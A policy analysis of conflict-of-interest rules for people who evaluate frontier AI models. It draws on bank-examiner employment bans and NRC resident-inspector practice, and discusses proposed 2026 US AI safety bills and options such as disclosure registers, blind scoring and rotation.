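A 2004 law bars senior bank examiners from accepting pay from a bank they examined, whether as an employee, officer, director or consultant, for a year after leaving their agency. Congress passed it after a Senate inquiry found that the lead examiner of Riggs Bank had gone to work there. The banking agencies put the law into effect with the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

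The ban applies only to someone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in the job, according to the eCFR's *One-year post-employment restrictions*. Under the Federal Reserve's version, the work must also be a substantial part of the examiner's duties and involve routine contact with the bank's staff. The head of the agency can waive the ban if that won't harm the integrity of the agency's supervision (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). If an examiner breaks the ban, regulators can have them removed from the new job.

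A word-for-word copy of the bank examiner rule would miss most AI evaluators, because many tests take only days or weeks. An AI version could cover anyone who led a test of a lab's model in the past year. But someone who led tests of four labs' models could not join any of them, while a bank examiner has thousands of other banks to choose from. CAISI also has no power to remove anyone from a job at a lab, so Congress would have to create a penalty for the evaluator.

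A waiting period before evaluators could take a lab job would make such jobs less attractive and help protect confidential knowledge. Labs release new models every few months, so a six-month wait might achieve most of what a one-year wait would.

A long wait could deter people who plan to spend only a few years in government. Paying them while they wait would help. If five CAISI evaluators a year left for labs, paying each of them for six months at a $195,000 annual salary would cost about $490,000 a year, or 5% of the budget. Limiting the ban to labs whose models they had tested would also help. Kempf's findings on rating analysts support a narrow ban, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from being lenient towards other possible employers, as patent examiners were.

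The case for longer waits on entry is weaker. Adding a second year to the American restriction on testing a former employer's models would give loyalties and grudges more time to fade, but by then a recruit's knowledge of her old lab's safeguards might be too old to be useful. Britain and the EU have no fixed period and could usefully add a short one.

### Telling readers about evaluators' ties

CAISI and AISI could publish registers of their evaluators' interests, as the European Commission does for its scientific panel. If the registers listed shares and former jobs, readers would know something about who wrote a report when judging it, and researchers could begin to look for patterns. The registers wouldn't reveal evaluators' loyalties or hopes.

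Publishing evaluators' finances would take very little staff time, but some candidates might refuse to allow it. It would also create a security risk, because evaluators know how to break the safeguards on unreleased models, and a public list of their names, employers and wealth would help anyone who wanted to bribe or hack them. After what happened to Collin Burns, evaluators might also fear that a hostile administration would use the list to decide whom to dismiss.

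A short statement in each report would avoid most of these problems. An institute could state, for example, that two of the six people who scored the test had worked for the developer in the past five years, and that none of the six owned shares in any AI company. It could keep the names in an internal register for auditors. In a very small team, colleagues and the lab could probably still identify the evaluators, but most readers could not.

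Deciding which ties count is harder. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some private evaluators have been attacked over their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund a lot of AI safety research. A register limited to companies would miss these ties. It could sensibly cover money and employment, including grants from foundations with a large stake in a lab, but asking about every belief and friendship would be intrusive and probably useless.

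### A second signature and a hidden name

An institute could require two people to sign each evaluation, at least one of whom has no financial or employment tie to the developer. This would help with most kinds of bias, including grudges, unless both people share the bias, as they might if both hoped to work for the same lab.

A qualified second person is hard to find in a small team. CAISI could borrow someone from AISI, since the two institutes already run some tests together, and lend its own staff in return.

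The second signatory might defer to the colleague who knows the model best. To make that less likely, she could score a sample of the transcripts before reading the first evaluator's conclusions, and the institute could record where they disagreed.

An evaluator could also score transcripts without knowing whose model produced them. Repeat scoring could serve as a research method, but an institute could also make a smaller version part of every test. If a test produces 1,000 transcripts and each takes five minutes to score, rescoring all of them takes about 83 hours. Rescoring a random tenth takes about eight hours, plus the time needed to remove the names.

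Hiding the developer's name from the people who score test transcripts reduces the influence of shares, friendships and job hopes on the scores, but not on the testing itself. The institute can still tell scorers the model's settings, because an answer that is alarming from a finished product may be expected from a version with its safeguards switched off.

### Who would do the testing under the 2026 bills?

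Three proposals in Congress would make evaluators' conflicts of interest more important, because each would let the government block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the proposals differ on who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private organisations to verify that models are safe.

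If SAFE's evaluators were federal employees, section 208 and the impartiality rules would apply to them automatically. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, so officials who decided on approvals could hardly argue that their work had no direct effect on the developer's finances. But neither Hashim and colleagues nor *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of SAFE, mentions new conflict rules for evaluators. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text, so they could add such rules.

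Federal conflict-of-interest law for officials doesn't normally cover private verifiers, so a bill that relies on them needs its own rules. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department license verifiers only if they showed "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Verifiers would have to report their sources of funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. They could lose their licence if their independence later weakened.

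The same version also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A developer could not choose an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. That clearly rules out an audit firm that owns shares in the lab, but it may not rule out a firm whose lead auditor owns shares or used to work there. The bill also called for auditors with experience employing frontier safety experts, many of whom come from the labs. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and these clauses may have changed.

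Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let labs pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would stop labs from paying more for a favourable report, but evaluators would still know that a lab could respond to a harsh one by hiring someone else next year. Labs could instead pay into a common fund, with the department choosing who tests each model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the draft as a whole as much weaker than FRONTIER. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that FRONTIER also lacks truly independent verification.

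Private auditing will begin before Congress settles any of this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in three states, including Illinois, where SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Limits on these auditors' shareholdings and past employment will have to come from the Illinois law, the auditing profession or the audit firms themselves. The firms will also compete with CAISI for the same few experts.

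### Evaluators inside the labs

SAFE's sponsors want evaluators inside labs, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the same in November 2026. The closest precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors, who are based at nuclear plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces them to a 1974 pilot. The programme grew quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors.

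A legal right to be inside a lab would make evaluators more independent in one way, because they would no longer need the company's goodwill to see its models. But they would also work beside its engineers every day. Even an evaluator who had never worked in the industry could make friends at the lab, hear about vacancies, or start to worry about the company's launch dates. She could also fall out with a manager and become too harsh. The NRC's rules cover both risks, requiring inspectors to be free from "both partiality and antagonism".

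The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, updated in March 2025, describes how managers try to keep inspectors objective. Resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Their managers watch them at work at least once a year where practicable, and record the inspectors' objectivity in annual reviews. Senior managers also ask the plant's managers for feedback and must check any complaints. An AI agency should be careful about seeking such feedback from labs, since a lab could use complaints to get rid of a tough evaluator.

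The NRC's 2013 rules also limited inspectors to seven years at a site. The 2025 update doesn't include that limit, though another document may still set it. The agency has long had to weigh objectivity against experience. NRC staff (1997) reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and that more had left in each of the previous four years.

AI evaluators would probably need to move much sooner than every seven years because labs change so fast, but each handover takes extra staff time. The NRC's June 2026 guidance for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities suggests that a new inspector overlap with the old one for about three months. An overlap that long would require about 25% more staff time with one-year postings, 12.5% more with two-year postings, and less than 4% more with seven-year postings. Two-year postings seem a reasonable starting point.

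An evaluator who moved straight from one lab to a competitor could take the first lab's secrets with her, and after two years there she would know far more of them than someone who only tests its models. To reduce that risk, she could spend six months at headquarters between postings. She would still gather the evidence at each lab, since she knows it best, but headquarters staff, who don't work alongside the lab's employees, could make the final judgement on her findings.

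Labs could fairly ask who else in government sees an evaluator's findings, given the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described. Rules on shares and jobs do not protect against political pressure, so a law that puts evaluators inside labs would also need to specify who can give them orders and who can read their reports.

The one-year job ban for bank examiners would suit evaluators based at a single lab better than those who test many companies' models. Such an evaluator would easily pass the ban's two-month threshold and would be in contact with the lab's staff every day. The ban would keep her from joining that lab for a year, but she could still work for any other lab.
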